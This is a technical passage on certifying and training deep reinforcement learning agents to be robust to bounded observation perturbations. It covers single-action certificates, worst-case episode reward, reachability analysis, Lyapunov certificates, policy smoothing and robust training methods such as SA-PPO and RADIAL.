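Too large an ε makes the agent overcautious. In collision avoidance, Everett and colleagues saw the reward drop significantly once ε exceeded about 0.2. At ε = 2.0, the agent ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal, even though its observations were exact.

Loose bounds explain only part of this. Everett and colleagues repeated the collision-avoidance test with the triangle programme, which is tighter than Fast-Lin, and got the same action more than 99% of the time for ε below 0.1. The bounds got looser at larger radii. In one scene, the lowest value found by densely sampling the box was 0.3, while the certified bound was 0.16. But in Pong the score still fell once ε exceeded the real shift, even though the minima were exact.

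The rule is cautious because it is based only on the worst state in the box, however unlikely. If every action could lead to a collision from somewhere in the box, the agent may stop or retreat, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Lütjens and colleagues suspect that poor Q-network estimates also contribute, because a large box includes states far from the training data.

Choosing ε is harder if the sensor noise has no upper limit. For Gaussian noise, Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε to twice the standard deviation, which covers about 95% of errors in a single coordinate. With four independent coordinates, the box contains the true state only about 83% of the time.

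### True state and observation

In a simulator, a tester knows the true observation x and can centre the perturbation set on it, so a certificate covers everything the adversary could show the agent in that state. A deployed agent has only x̂ and must centre the set there. If no coordinate of x̂ is off by more than ε, the set contains x, and any bound that holds throughout the set also holds at x. Proving that the action is constant throughout the set therefore proves that the agent chooses the same action it would have chosen with the true observation.

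The two kinds of certificate can disagree. Suppose the true observation is (1, 0) and ε = 0.2. A tester can certify that the plain agent picks A whatever the adversary shows it. But if the adversary shows (0.8, 0), the box around that observation includes (0.6, 0), where B is better by 0.3, so the agent cannot certify A at run time. The plain agent still picks A, but adding the CARRL defence makes it switch to B, because the exact bounds over the box are 1.6 for A and 1.9 for B. At the true observation, B is worth 0.5 less than A.

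The run-time check succeeds on every observation the adversary can show only if A is the best action everywhere within 2ε of the true observation, because the box around x̂ can reach that far. A's true limit is 0.25, so ε must be below 0.125. Under this stronger condition, CARRL with exact minima also always picks A.

A certificate for the plain policy does not apply to CARRL, which can choose different actions from the same Q-network. Similarly, a certificate for a smoothed policy does not apply to the unsmoothed one. *CROP* (2021) smooths a policy by replacing each Q-value with its average over observations with added Gaussian noise. This average changes gradually, so a gap between the top two actions guarantees that the choice stays the same within a certain distance. More noise makes the average smoother but also narrows the gap. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*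 (2026) computes certificates of this type, but they don't cover the policies it deploys, which are unsmoothed because smoothing reduces the success rate without attacks to about 65%.

### States outside the test episodes

The ACR covers only the states the agent visited during testing, and a new starting position can lead to states that nobody has checked. Zhang and colleagues point out that this limitation applies even to their Pong agent, whose actions were all certified in testing. The game starts at random, and enumerating every start is impractical. Verified error for image classifiers has the same limitation, because it is measured on a particular test set.

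Oikarinen and colleagues reject the common name "certified defense" for training methods such as their own, RADIAL, as misleading because the training provides no certificates on unseen data. It makes certificates easier to obtain, but someone still has to compute one for each new observation. CARRL computes its bounds on every observation it receives, so it can give a guarantee in states that never came up in testing.

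Tests can still support a statistical claim about new episodes. If 50 independent episodes contain no uncertified action, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about 6% of new episodes from the same distribution will contain one. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) applies statistical reasoning to a robot that acts on camera images. The method shifts the camera at random by up to 1 degree and 1 millimetre along each axis, and records the largest resulting change in the robot's actions, excluding the gripper. Ranking these changes across a set of calibration runs gives a probabilistic limit for new runs. This limit applies to random shifts and may not hold for the worst shift.

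For some networks, such as the ACAS Xu networks, one can certify whole regions of the input space instead of single observations. This is much harder for camera images, because a box around one image contains only a tiny fraction of the images that the agent might see.

### Estimated value and real reward

L_a is a lower bound on the Q-network's output, which may be a poor estimate of the reward. If the network outputs 10 for an action throughout the box, the bound can be 10 even if the action always ends in a crash.

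Lütjens and colleagues assume that training has found the optimal Q-function, Q*. Everett and colleagues also consider a weaker assumption, that every estimate is within α of Q*. The action's optimal value is then at least L_a − α. Subtracting α from every action's lower bound does not change CARRL's choice, but the bound on how much value the agent might be giving up grows by 2α. In practice α is unknown, and Everett and colleagues describe guaranteed convergence as a major open problem in deep learning.

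They also extend CARRL to policy networks with discrete actions by using the logits in place of Q-values. The lower bounds then no longer measure reward. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the action probabilities unchanged, even if that amount differs between observations. But an amount that varies between observations can change which action has the highest lower bound, so CARRL may choose different actions for two networks that behave identically without it.

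Even if the Q-network were perfect, L_a would not be a guaranteed lower bound on the agent's expected return. Q* assumes that the agent acts optimally from the next step on, and therefore that its observations are correct. An adversary that also perturbs later observations can push the expected return below L_a.

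## Certifying the outcome of a whole episode

Users of an agent mostly care about how an episode turns out, for example whether a robot arrives or how much reward it collects. Certificates for single actions can guarantee this outcome if a verifier certifies every action a Q-network agent takes during the episode. An adversary then cannot change the first action, so, given the same random events, the agent reaches the same second state as it would without the adversary. The same argument applies at every later step. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the certificates together therefore guarantee the total reward from that starting point. But a single uncertified action removes this guarantee, because a different action can lead to states for which nobody has computed a bound.

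### Why safe steps do not add up to a safe episode

With continuous actions the chain breaks at once, since almost any perturbation changes the action a little. Consider a robot that drives along a corridor with walls 1 metre to either side of the centre line. Its state s is its distance from the centre line in metres, with negative numbers on the left. At each step it moves sideways by its action a, so the next state is s + a. Its position sensor can be off by up to 0.2. Let ŝ be the observed position, and compare two policies:

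- the correcting policy, a = −ŝ/2, which steers back towards the centre
- the runaway policy, a = ŝ/2, which steers away from it

Both policies have the same step-wise certificate, which guarantees that no perturbation changes the action by more than 0.1 in any state. Both also keep a robot that starts at the centre there if the sensor is exact. Under attack, the correcting policy halves the existing error at each step before the adversary adds at most 0.1, so the robot always stays within 0.2 metres of the centre. The runaway policy instead multiplies the existing error by 1.5, and the robot can hit a wall on the fifth step.

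Oikarinen and colleagues similarly note that, with discrete actions, one changed action early in an episode can put the agent on an entirely different trajectory, so a high action certification rate need not mean a high reward under attack. How much a changed action matters also depends on its timing. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) gives the example of Pong, where the agent's actions matter much less while the ball is far away than when it is about to reach the paddle.

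Experiments with navigating robots show that a policy can be safer than another when judged state by state and still collide more often. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) enclosed all the actions a policy could take in a given state under bounded sensor error. They used Taylor models, which combine a polynomial with an interval for the remaining error. Their safety rate is the share of tested states in which the whole enclosure stays within set safety margins. TD3, a successor of DDPG, had a safety rate of 98.4% and collided in 15.0% of runs. RCPO, a method that limits the average amount of unsafe behaviour, had a safety rate of 97.4% and collided in 4.0% of runs.

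VIA, He and colleagues' own method, trains the policy to limit the cost of its worst runs. It did best on both measures, with a safety rate of 99.1% and collisions in 1.7% of runs. Even in the runs that ended in a collision, 94.4% of VIA's states passed the check, so a few bad states are enough to make an episode fail.

### The strongest adversary against a fixed policy

To analyse whole episodes, Zhang and colleagues define a state-adversarial Markov decision process. It takes an ordinary Markov decision process with reward function R and transition probabilities p, and adds a perturbation set B(s) for each state s. In state s, the adversary shows the agent a state ŝ from B(s). The policy π then picks action a with probability π(a | ŝ), and the environment moves from the true state s to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a).

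Let Ṽ(s) be the expected return from s when the policy stays fixed and the adversary does as much harm as it can. It obeys a Bellman equation:

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)].

The Bellman equation for Q-learning takes a maximum over the agent's actions. Here the agent's policy is fixed, so the equation instead takes a minimum over the observations the adversary can show. The adversary in effect faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which its action is the observation it shows and its reward is the negative of the agent's. Standard theory then implies that at least one strongest adversary needs neither randomness nor memory.

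For a small environment, we can solve the equation iteratively. We start from any guess for Ṽ, compute the right-hand side for every state, use the result as the next guess, and repeat. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99, about 460 rounds are enough to reduce it to 1% of its original size.

We can work out Ṽ by hand for Zhang and colleagues' three-state environment. In each state the agent can stay or move to the next state. Moving earns a reward of 1 in the first state, and staying earns 1 in the other two. Without an adversary, the best policy earns 1 at every step, so with γ = 0.99 every state is worth 100. Now suppose an adversary can show the agent any state. It shows the second state when the agent is in the first, and the first state when the agent is in either of the others. The agent then always chooses the action that earns 0, so Ṽ is 0 in every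 state.

A policy that flips a coin ignores its observations, so it is worth 50 in every state with or without the adversary. A policy that always stays also ignores its observations, and is worth 0 in the first state and 100 in the other two. No policy here is best in all three states.

This calculation requires the transition probabilities and must cover every state and perturbation, which rules it out for an agent that plays from camera images. Since the adversary's problem is a decision process, one could instead train an adversary by reinforcement learning, but like any attack, this gives only an upper bound on the worst-case return.

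### How much value a change in the actions can cost

Zhang and colleagues also derive a bound that avoids solving the Bellman equation. It uses the total variation distance between two distributions over actions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of actions. Let D be the largest such distance between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ), over all states s and all ŝ in B(s). If V(s) is the value of the policy without an adversary, then in every state

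V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ αD, where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|.

The constant α is large. For γ = 0.99, the fraction γ/(1 − γ)² is 9,900, so α is about 19,800 · max|R|. The discounted return always lies between −100 · max|R| and 100 · max|R|, so no adversary can lower it by more than 200 · max|R|. The bound is therefore informative only if D is below 200/19,800, or about 0.01. If rewards are never negative, this threshold halves.

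The square in the formula makes sense if we think of 1/(1 − γ) as the number of steps that matter, here 100. The adversary has about 100 chances to change the action, and each change can affect the rewards of about 100 later steps. A shorter horizon makes α smaller. For γ = 0.9, α is 182 · max|R|, and the bound is informative up to D = 0.11.

For a policy that always takes its highest-scored action, D can only be 0 or 1, so the bound on the loss is either zero or too loose to be useful. In the three-state environment, D is 1 and the bound is about 19,800, while the real loss is 100.

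A PPO agent can have a value of D in between, but 0.01 is a strict requirement. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and a mean that perturbations can shift by 0.1, the bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence shows only that D ≤ 0.1. The allowed loss is then 1,980 · max|R|, ten times more than the agent could possibly lose. To show that D ≤ 0.01 in the same way, the shift in the mean would have to be at most 0.01, or 2% of the standard deviation, in every state the environment allows. Zhang and colleagues mainly use the result to justify penalising changes in the action distribution during training.

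### Searching the tree of possible actions

A more direct approach is to try everything the adversary could make the agent do. At each step, bounds on the network's outputs rule out some actions, and the simulation tries each action that is left and continues from the resulting states. If only one is left, that action is certified. With m possible actions at each of n uncertified steps, there are up to mⁿ runs. An episode of 1,000 steps in which 98% of the actions are certified has 20 uncertified steps, so with two options at each there are about a million runs. If only 95% are certified, there are about 10¹⁵ runs.

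Oikarinen and colleagues call the lowest total reward in this tree the absolute worst-case reward (AWC). If both the policy and the environment are deterministic, the AWC is a lower bound on the worst-case return, because the interval bounds are sound and the tree therefore contains every run the adversary could force. In a random environment, the search covers only one outcome of each action it tries, and another outcome could be worse. Even in a deterministic environment, the bound holds only for the state where the search starts.

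Since the full search takes exponential time, Oikarinen and colleagues propose a shortcut, the greedy worst-case reward (GWC). It follows a single path through the tree:

1. Compute a lower and an upper bound on the score of each action over the perturbation set.
2. Discard every action whose upper bound is below the highest lower bound.
3. Among the remaining actions, take the one with the lowest score on the unperturbed observation, add its reward to the total, and go on to the next state.

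The running time grows only linearly with episode length, but the result is no longer a lower bound. The action with the lowest Q-value is the worst one only if the Q-network is accurate and the adversary makes no further perturbations. An adversary might allow a good action now because it leads to a state where a later perturbation does far more damage.

GWC can also be too pessimistic. In the two-action example at (1, 0) with ε = 0.2, no perturbation makes the agent prefer action B. But A's score ranges from 2.2 to 3.8 and B's from 2.1 to 2.9. Because these ranges overlap, GWC treats B as possible, and it selects B because B's unperturbed score of 2.5 is lower than A's 3. A bound on the margin would have excluded B. In a deterministic setting, GWC and the true worst-case return are both at least as high as AWC, but GWC can be higher or lower than the true worst-case return.

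Oikarinen and colleagues compared GWC with AWC on the video game Freeway, in which the player crosses a busy road. To keep the full search feasible, they checked only whether the agent was certain to earn its first point within 80 frames. The two measures agreed on every episode at three of the five perturbation radii tested, which ranged from 1.0 to 1.5 grey levels. At the other two, 1.3 and 1.4, they agreed on 37 of 40 episodes, and GWC overestimated the worst-case reward on the remaining three. The action certification rate tracked AWC less closely. These results are encouraging for GWC as an estimate of AWC, but the test covered only one short task, and a longer episode gives an adversary more chances to forgo immediate damage in order to do greater damage later.

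### Pushing sets of states through the loop

When actions are continuous, the adversary can cause infinitely many actions, so a tree search can't cover them all. Closed-loop reachability follows whole sets of states instead. It starts with a set that contains every possible initial state. At each step, it enlarges the set by ε to include all possible observations, bounds the policy's actions over these observations, and applies the environment's dynamics to get a set that contains every possible next state. If none of these sets of states contains an unsafe state, no adversary limited to ε can make the agent unsafe during the steps analyzed.

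Each set is a little too large, and the excess carries over into the calculation for the next step. If the correcting policy starts from the centre of the corridor and the position lies in an interval of radius r, the observation has radius r + 0.2 and the action has half that radius. Interval arithmetic adds the radii of position and action, which gives a next radius of 1.5r + 0.1. The true next radius is 0.5r + 0.1, because the action partly cancels the position.

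| Steps | Largest true distance from the centre | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| 2 | 0.15 m | 0.25 m |
| 5 | 0.19 m | 1.32 m |
| 10 | 0.20 m | 11.3 m |
| 20 | 0.20 m | 665 m |

After five steps, the interval bound can no longer rule out a collision. Its values equal the distances the runaway policy can reach, because interval arithmetic uses the size of each weight but not its sign. The bound therefore can't distinguish a policy that corrects errors from one that amplifies them.

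Linear bounds can capture this distinction because they express the action in terms of the position. The next position is then within 0.1 of s/2, and this bound is exact because the policy is linear. A ReLU or tanh policy adds relaxation error at every step. Treating T steps as one deep network with T copies of the policy, and working backwards from the last state to the first, can reduce this error because contributions from different steps can cancel. But CROWN's computation grows with the square of the number of layers, so ten steps take about 100 times as much as one.

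Marzari and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Michael Everett and others that carries linear relaxations through the policy and the dynamics in this way. The method becomes more conservative as the horizon grows, and it has to split the set of states into smaller parts to stay precise, which limits the size of the problems it can handle. Policies with memory are even harder to verify because the analysis also has to enclose their hidden states. The enclosure may include hidden states that no real history could produce, which can cause false alarms. Marzari and colleagues also note that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks, which makes methods difficult to compare.

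### CAROL and learned dynamics

Reachability analysis requires a formula for the environment's dynamics, which reinforcement learning usually lacks. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) introduces CAROL, a framework that learns a model of the dynamics from experience. It trains a neural network to predict the next state and reward, then passes intervals through the policy and this model in turn.

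CAROL considers the worst case over adversaries but averages over the environment's randomness. It draws a starting state and a set of random events, keeps these fixed, and computes an interval that contains the total reward for every possible adversary. At each step, it widens the intervals for the predicted states and rewards by ε_E, the measured error of the environment model. The certified reward is the average of the lower ends of the total-reward intervals over N such draws.

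Yang and colleagues illustrate the calculation with an agent that starts at s = 1, takes its observation as its action a, earns s + a, and moves to s + a plus random noise with mean zero. The adversary can shift each observation by up to 0.5 in either direction. The first action is therefore between 0.5 and 1.5, and the first reward between 1.5 and 2.5. Leaving out the noise, the next state is in the same range as the first reward, so the second observation is between 1 and 3 and the second reward between 2.5 and 5.5. The expected total over the two steps is at least 4, compared with 6 without an adversary. The bound is exact here because a lower state leads to a lower action and both reduce the reward, but it would be loose for a policy that corrects its errors.

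The guarantee is probabilistic. Let R be the true expected return against the strongest adversary and R̂ the certified reward over T steps. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≥ R̂ − √(Var/(δN)) − [1 − (1 − δ_E)ᵀ] · C.

Var is the variance of the lower ends across draws, δ_E is the probability that a prediction is off by more than ε_E, and C is a constant. The middle term accounts for using a finite number of draws, and equals 0.9 standard deviations with 25 draws and δ = 0.05. The last term accounts for model errors larger than ε_E and grows with the horizon. Yang and colleagues use δ_E = 0.1, which makes the factor in front of C 0.65 after ten steps and 0.88 after 20. The certified rewards in their experiments are values of R̂, before either term is subtracted.

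The theorem also assumes that the environment's noise is normally distributed with the same spread in every state, and that the model's error limits hold for every state and action. Practitioners estimate those limits from data, but an adversary may steer the agent into states that the data hardly cover, where the model is likely to be less accurate.

During training, CAROL compares the reward of a short simulated run without an adversary with the guaranteed reward of the same run, and penalises the policy if the gap exceeds a set tolerance. Yang and colleagues tested it on four simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics engine. They trained with radii of 0.05 or 0.075 but certified at only 1/255, or about 0.004, because bounds over many steps loosen quickly. CAROL's policies had better certified rewards than policies that other methods trained for robustness at each step. But CAROL could no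 longer give a good guarantee after ten steps for Ant, a four-legged robot, or after 20 for the running robot HalfCheetah. Episodes in these environments normally last up to 1,000 steps.

### Requirements that extend over time

Total reward expresses some requirements poorly, such as "return to the charger at least once every ten steps". Temporal logic can state them precisely, using operators such as "always" and "eventually". To check such a formula exactly, one can translate it into an automaton, a machine that tracks which parts of the requirement the run has met so far, and analyse it together with the environment. Marzari and colleagues warn that the combined system can be exponentially larger than the original, which makes the approach intractable for high-dimensional problems or long horizons.

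Interval bounds give an incomplete check that takes less computation. At each step, let the score be the charger's radius minus the robot's distance from the charger, which is positive when the robot is at the charger. "Eventually" then becomes a maximum over steps and "always" a minimum. The requirement above becomes the minimum, over all ten-step windows, of the largest score in each window, and it holds if that minimum is positive. Minimum and maximum never decrease when an input increases, so intervals pass through them as easily as through a ReLU.

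Sumanth Dathathri, Sven Gowal and others used similar guaranteed bounds to train networks on temporal specifications, including one for a robot that must visit a charging station periodically. This extends verified training from the robustness of one output to a property of a sequence, but the bounds still have to stay tight enough to be useful through every step.

### Lyapunov certificates

A Lyapunov certificate avoids the build-up of errors by checking a single step from every state in a region, instead of many steps from one state. A Lyapunov function V gives each state a non-negative number that is zero only at the goal. If V falls at every step, the system approaches the goal however long the episode lasts. When the sensor can always be wrong, V can be guaranteed to fall only outside some small region around the goal, and a second check must show that the system stays in that region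 once it arrives.

In the corridor, V can be the distance from the centre. The correcting policy turns a distance |s| into at most |s|/2 + 0.1, which is smaller than |s| whenever |s| is above 0.2. Interval bounds can prove almost as much if we split the corridor into boxes. For a position between l and u on the right-hand side, the upper bound on the next position is u − l/2 + 0.1. This is below l, and so below every position in the box, if u < 1.5l − 0.1. Five boxes with edges at 0.35, 0.42, 0.5, 0.6, 0.75 and 1 meet this condition.

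Three more boxes, with edges at 0, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.35, show that a robot within 0.35 metres of the centre stays there. By symmetry, the same holds on the left. A robot that starts anywhere between the walls therefore never hits one, and it eventually comes within 0.35 metres of the centre and stays there. When we used the same interval arithmetic for reachability, it could not rule out a crash after five steps.

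For a real robot, both the policy and V are usually neural networks, and the condition compares V before and after a step computed from the policy and the dynamics. Verified training can make the condition easier to prove. CT-BaB (certified training with branch and bound), a method by Zhouxing Shi and others, trains on guaranteed bounds over boxes that cover the region of interest, and during training it splits the boxes whose bounds are still poor.

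The method still needs a model of the dynamics, and the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Marzari and colleagues conclude that learned certificates of this kind shift the work of verification to the certificate itself. A Lyapunov function proves that the agent reaches its goal and stays near it, but this may provide little information about the agent's reward.

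A wrapper around the policy can sometimes supply such a guarantee without analyzing the learned network. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) starts from a fallback controller that provably reaches the goal, though perhaps slowly or inefficiently. At each step, the CALF-Wrapper uses the value estimate from reinforcement learning and a random number to choose between the learned policy's action and the fallback's. Each choice takes one evaluation of the value network and some comparisons.

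Malaniya and colleagues prove that the combination still reaches the goal under their assumptions, and they bound how long it is likely to take. In four simulated tasks, it achieved the highest possible goal-reaching rate. The wrapper doesn't prevent collisions on the way, and its theory assumes that the agent sees the true state. Extending the guarantee to an adversary that alters the observations would require at least a fallback controller that reaches the goal despite those alterations.

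### Certifying total reward by adding noise

In policy smoothing, by Kumar and colleagues, the agent adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before it chooses an action. The method needs neither bounds on the network nor a model of the environment. The adversary has a budget B for the whole episode, which limits the square root of the sum of squares of all its changes to the observations. It can spread this budget evenly or save it for the most important steps.

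Suppose the smoothed agent reaches a certain total reward with probability p when there is no adversary. Against any adversary within the budget, it still does so with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For p = 0.95, the guaranteed probability is 0.87 if B is half of σ, 0.74 if B equals σ, and 0.36 if B is twice σ.

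The same formula was already known for image classifiers, but its proof does not apply to games. An adversary in a game can react to the noise in earlier observations, so the sum of noise and perturbation no longer has a normal distribution. Kumar and colleagues proved that reacting this way does not weaken the guarantee. In the worst case over all possible games, the adversary uses its whole budget on a single coordinate of the first observation. They also constructed a game that attains the bound, so nobody can improve it without further assumptions about the game or the policy.

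Kumar and colleagues obtained p by having the smoothed agent play 10,000 episodes, using a confidence level of 95%. For games with many possible scores, they estimated the probability of every total reward from the same episodes, applied the formula at each threshold, and combined the results into a lower bound on the expected total. With these settings, the statistical error in each estimated probability is at most 1.4 percentage points.

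Kumar and colleagues tested cartpole, Freeway, a single round of Pong, and Mountain Car, a continuous-action task in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. In cartpole and Pong, the reward they could guarantee for smoothed agents under any attack was higher than the reward undefended agents earned under an actual attack. The smoothed agents earned much more under attack than the guaranteed reward, but they could not tell whether the guarantee was loose or the attack was weak.

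CROP uses smoothed Q-values to certify single actions, and it also certifies cumulative reward. One procedure applies smoothing to the whole episode, and another searches the tree of actions that the single-step certificates do not rule out. Yang and colleagues note that CROP certifies existing policies but does not train new ones.

Policy smoothing works less well for long episodes. Kumar and colleagues found that their certificates did not scale from one round of Pong to a full game. The budget also makes it hard to compare policy smoothing with methods that use a box of radius ε at every step. Changing each pixel of an 84 by 84 frame by 1/255 gives a perturbation of length 84/255, or about 0.33. A round of Pong takes about 100 steps, each with a new frame, so the total length is about 0.33 × √100 = 3.3. Covering that adversary with B no larger than σ would require noise with a standard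 deviation of at least 3.3, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

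## Training reinforcement learning agents with bounds in the loss

Reinforcement learning provides no label for the right action, so a Q-network cannot be trained on the IBP loss in the same way as an image classifier, even though the two have the same form. The agent only receives rewards for the actions it took, and has to infer from many rewards which action was best. A robust loss therefore has to protect the action that the agent or another network currently chooses, and early in training that action is often wrong.

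The targets also change during training, because a Q-network computes its target, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), from its own earlier weights. A loss that distorts the Q-values therefore distorts later targets. The agent's policy also determines its training data, whereas a classifier gets the same images whatever it predicts. An agent that acts badly may therefore never reach the states where it could learn to do better.

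### Why attacks during training backfired

The simplest defence is to attack the agent during training and leave the algorithm unchanged. Zhang and colleagues tried this with PPO on the simulated robots Hopper (one-legged), Walker2d (two-legged) and Humanoid. The table shows the average reward per episode with no attack at test time.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Attacks on half the training steps | Attacks on all training steps |
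|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 174 | 6 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | −11 | −113 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 234 | 141 |

These agents failed to learn the task, and they did worse under attack than ordinary agents. A likely reason is that a robot under constant attack falls over early in each episode, so its data contain little except falls. The feedback is also confusing, because the same false observation can stand for several true states, and an action that earns a reward in one of them may fail in another. In image classification, by contrast, a perturbed "eight" keeps its label, so the network still learns the right answer.

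The choice of attack may have made matters worse. PPO learns a value V(s) for each state but no Q-values, so the attack looked for the observation ŝ with the lowest V(ŝ). Zhang and colleagues point out that V(ŝ) is the value of actually being in ŝ, whereas the damage depends on what happens when the agent is in s but acts as if it were in ŝ.

Results were similar in video games. Training a DQN agent with attacks on half the frames lowered its Pong score from the maximum of 21 to about 10, and the agent still lost every point under attack.

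### A robust student beside an ordinary Q-network

*Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, Stalder and colleagues, 2019) introduces RS-DQN, which divides training between two networks. A Q-network trains in the ordinary way, while a student network learns to choose the same actions and also plays the game. Only the student trains with the robust loss, so this loss cannot directly distort the Q-network's moving targets, though it still affects which states the student visits.

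Both networks use a dueling architecture, which computes Q(s, a) from a state value V(s) and an advantage A(s, a) for each action. V(s) adds the same amount to every action's score and cancels in every margin, so only the advantages need bounds. If a* is the action that the Q-network prefers, the student's loss for each state is

(V_Q − V_S)² + λ · L_fit + (1 − λ) · L_int,

where V_Q and V_S are the two networks' state values, L_fit is the cross-entropy between the student's advantages and a*, and L_int is a similar loss computed from interval bounds. This treats a* as a label, much as in verified training of classifiers. Between frame 500,000 and frame 4 million, λ falls from 1 to 0 and ε rises from 0 to 1/255.

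The student's robustness came with lower scores in some games. It scored 32.5 in Freeway, compared with 33.0 for DQN, but only 5.1 in Pong, compared with 20.2. The comparison favours DQN somewhat, because Fischer and colleagues evaluated DQN's best snapshot but the student's final weights. Later papers often quote a Pong score of 19.73 for RS-DQN, which comes from a version that trains the student on attacks instead of interval bounds.

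### Penalising changes of action

Zhang and colleagues instead add a penalty to the agent's loss to reduce D, the largest change an adversary can cause in the distribution over actions, because their bound on the lost reward is proportional to D. They derive such a penalty for three algorithms and name the results SA-DQN, SA-PPO and SA-DDPG, where SA stands for state-adversarial.

For a Q-network, let a* be the action with the highest value at the true state s. The SA-DQN penalty is

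Σₛ max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and b ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, b) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c },

where the sum runs over a batch of states and c is a small positive number. The inner maximum is the smallest margin with its sign reversed. Once that margin exceeds c, the penalty stays constant and no longer affects the weights.

One can estimate the inner maximum with a PGD attack or bound it with a convex relaxation. In the two-action example at (1, 0) with ε = 0.2, the true smallest margin is 0.1. A perfect attack finds this margin, which exceeds c = 0.05, so the penalty has no gradient. Interval bounds with elision give a lower bound of −0.3 on the margin, so the penalty is 0.3 and training continues to tighten the bounds.

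For a PPO agent whose action distribution has mean μ(s) and fixed standard deviations σᵢ, the penalty is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence that a perturbation can cause:

½ Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of Σᵢ (μᵢ(ŝ) − μᵢ(s))²/σᵢ².

Plain gradient ascent cannot find this maximum if it starts at ŝ = s, because the squared differences and their gradient are zero there. Zhang and colleagues offer two solutions. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds random noise to each gradient step, which moves the search away from s, but it may still miss the worst observation. A convex relaxation bounds μ over the whole perturbation set and gives an upper limit on the penalty, which training then lowers.

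DDPG outputs a single action, so any change at all, however small, gives the largest possible D. Zhang and colleagues therefore imagine adding normal noise with standard deviation σ to the action. For small changes, the distance between the two noisy distributions is proportional to the change in the action divided by σ. This leads to the penalty

√(2/π) · (1/σ) · Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖₂,

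where ‖·‖₂ is the ordinary length of a vector. The constant in front matters little because an adjustable weight multiplies the whole penalty.

These penalties avoid the collapse in the table above because the agent still acts on true observations while it collects data. Without attacks, SA-PPO matched ordinary PPO's reward on Hopper and Walker2d and raised it on Humanoid from 5,271 to at least 6,400. Under the strongest attack tried on each robot, the SGLD version of SA-PPO earned more reward than the convex relaxation version on all three.

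### RADIAL and overlapping intervals

SA-DQN penalises a possible change of action even if the other action is nearly as good. RADIAL, a method by Oikarinen and colleagues, weights each possible change by how much it would cost. Its loss is κ · L_nom + (1 − κ) · L_adv, where L_nom is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss. For a Q-network,

L_adv = average over transitions of Σ_b D_b · max(0, U_b − L_a + D_b/2).

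Here a is the action the agent took, L_a is the IBP lower bound on its value, U_b is the IBP upper bound on the value of a rival action b, and D_b = max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)) is how much worse b appears to be. The extra D_b/2 requires a gap between the intervals, rather than just no overlap.

In the two-action example at ε = 0.2, A is worth 3 and has the interval [1.8, 4.2], and B is worth 2.5 and has the interval [2.1, 2.9]. If the agent took A, then D_B = 0.5 and

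L_adv = 0.5 × (2.9 − 1.8 + 0.25) = 0.5 × 1.35 = 0.675.

If B were worth 2.95 and its interval had the same width, the overlap would be larger, but the loss would be only 0.05 × (3.35 − 1.8 + 0.025), or about 0.08, because switching to B would lose almost no value. In the original example, the loss is zero when ε is at most 0.031.

RADIAL treats D_b as a constant when computing the gradient, because otherwise the network could reduce the loss by making all its Q-values equal. If the agent took B while exploring, D_A would be zero, so the loss would not penalize overlap between the bounds for B and those for the better action A. For A3C, an algorithm that trains a policy network with discrete actions, RADIAL weights the overlap between the logit bounds by differences in action probability.

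Oikarinen and colleagues also tried training with a strict upper bound on the loss under perturbation. Minimizing this bound moves the worst-case Q-value of the action taken towards the ordinary training target, and that of every other action towards the network's own unperturbed value. For DQN, this did worse than the overlap loss, even though it is the more direct analogue of verified training.

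Continuous actions have no separate intervals to compare, so RADIAL-PPO uses the strict bound. PPO normally computes the ratio ρ between the new and old probabilities of the action taken, and multiplies it by the action's advantage. It also clips ρ to between 1 − η and 1 + η, where η is a small number, so that one update cannot gain much from a large change in the policy. RADIAL-PPO replaces the new probability with its worst case and maximises

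min(ρ̂ · A, clip(ρ̂, 1 − η, 1 + η) · A).

ρ̂ uses the lower bound on the new probability if the advantage A is positive, and the upper bound otherwise. For example, if the old probability was 0.5, perturbations can move the new one between 0.4 and 0.6, and η = 0.2, then a good action with A = 2 contributes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and a bad action with A = −2 contributes 1.2 × (−2) = −2.4. Training therefore makes good actions likely and bad ones unlikely even under perturbation. For continuous actions, probability densities replace probabilities.

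Interval bounds become too loose to guide training as ε grows, which limits how far RADIAL can raise it. Wu and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, addressed this with BCL, which trains through a series of increasing radii, runs each stage several times and starts the next stage from the best result. BCL can skip the next few radii if the agent is already robust at them. One version keeps RADIAL's interval bounds, and another replaces them with attacks in RADIAL's strict loss. BCL's agents played Pong almost perfectly under attacks of up to 25/255. Attack-based training that raised ε without repeating stages worked very poorly.

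### Training on the long-run damage

A small change in an action can be harmless in one state and disastrous in another. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two routes home that earn the same reward when there is no adversary. One passes close to a bomb, so a slight deviation there ruins the episode. Penalising changes in the action makes deviations smaller but gives the agent no reason to choose the safer route.

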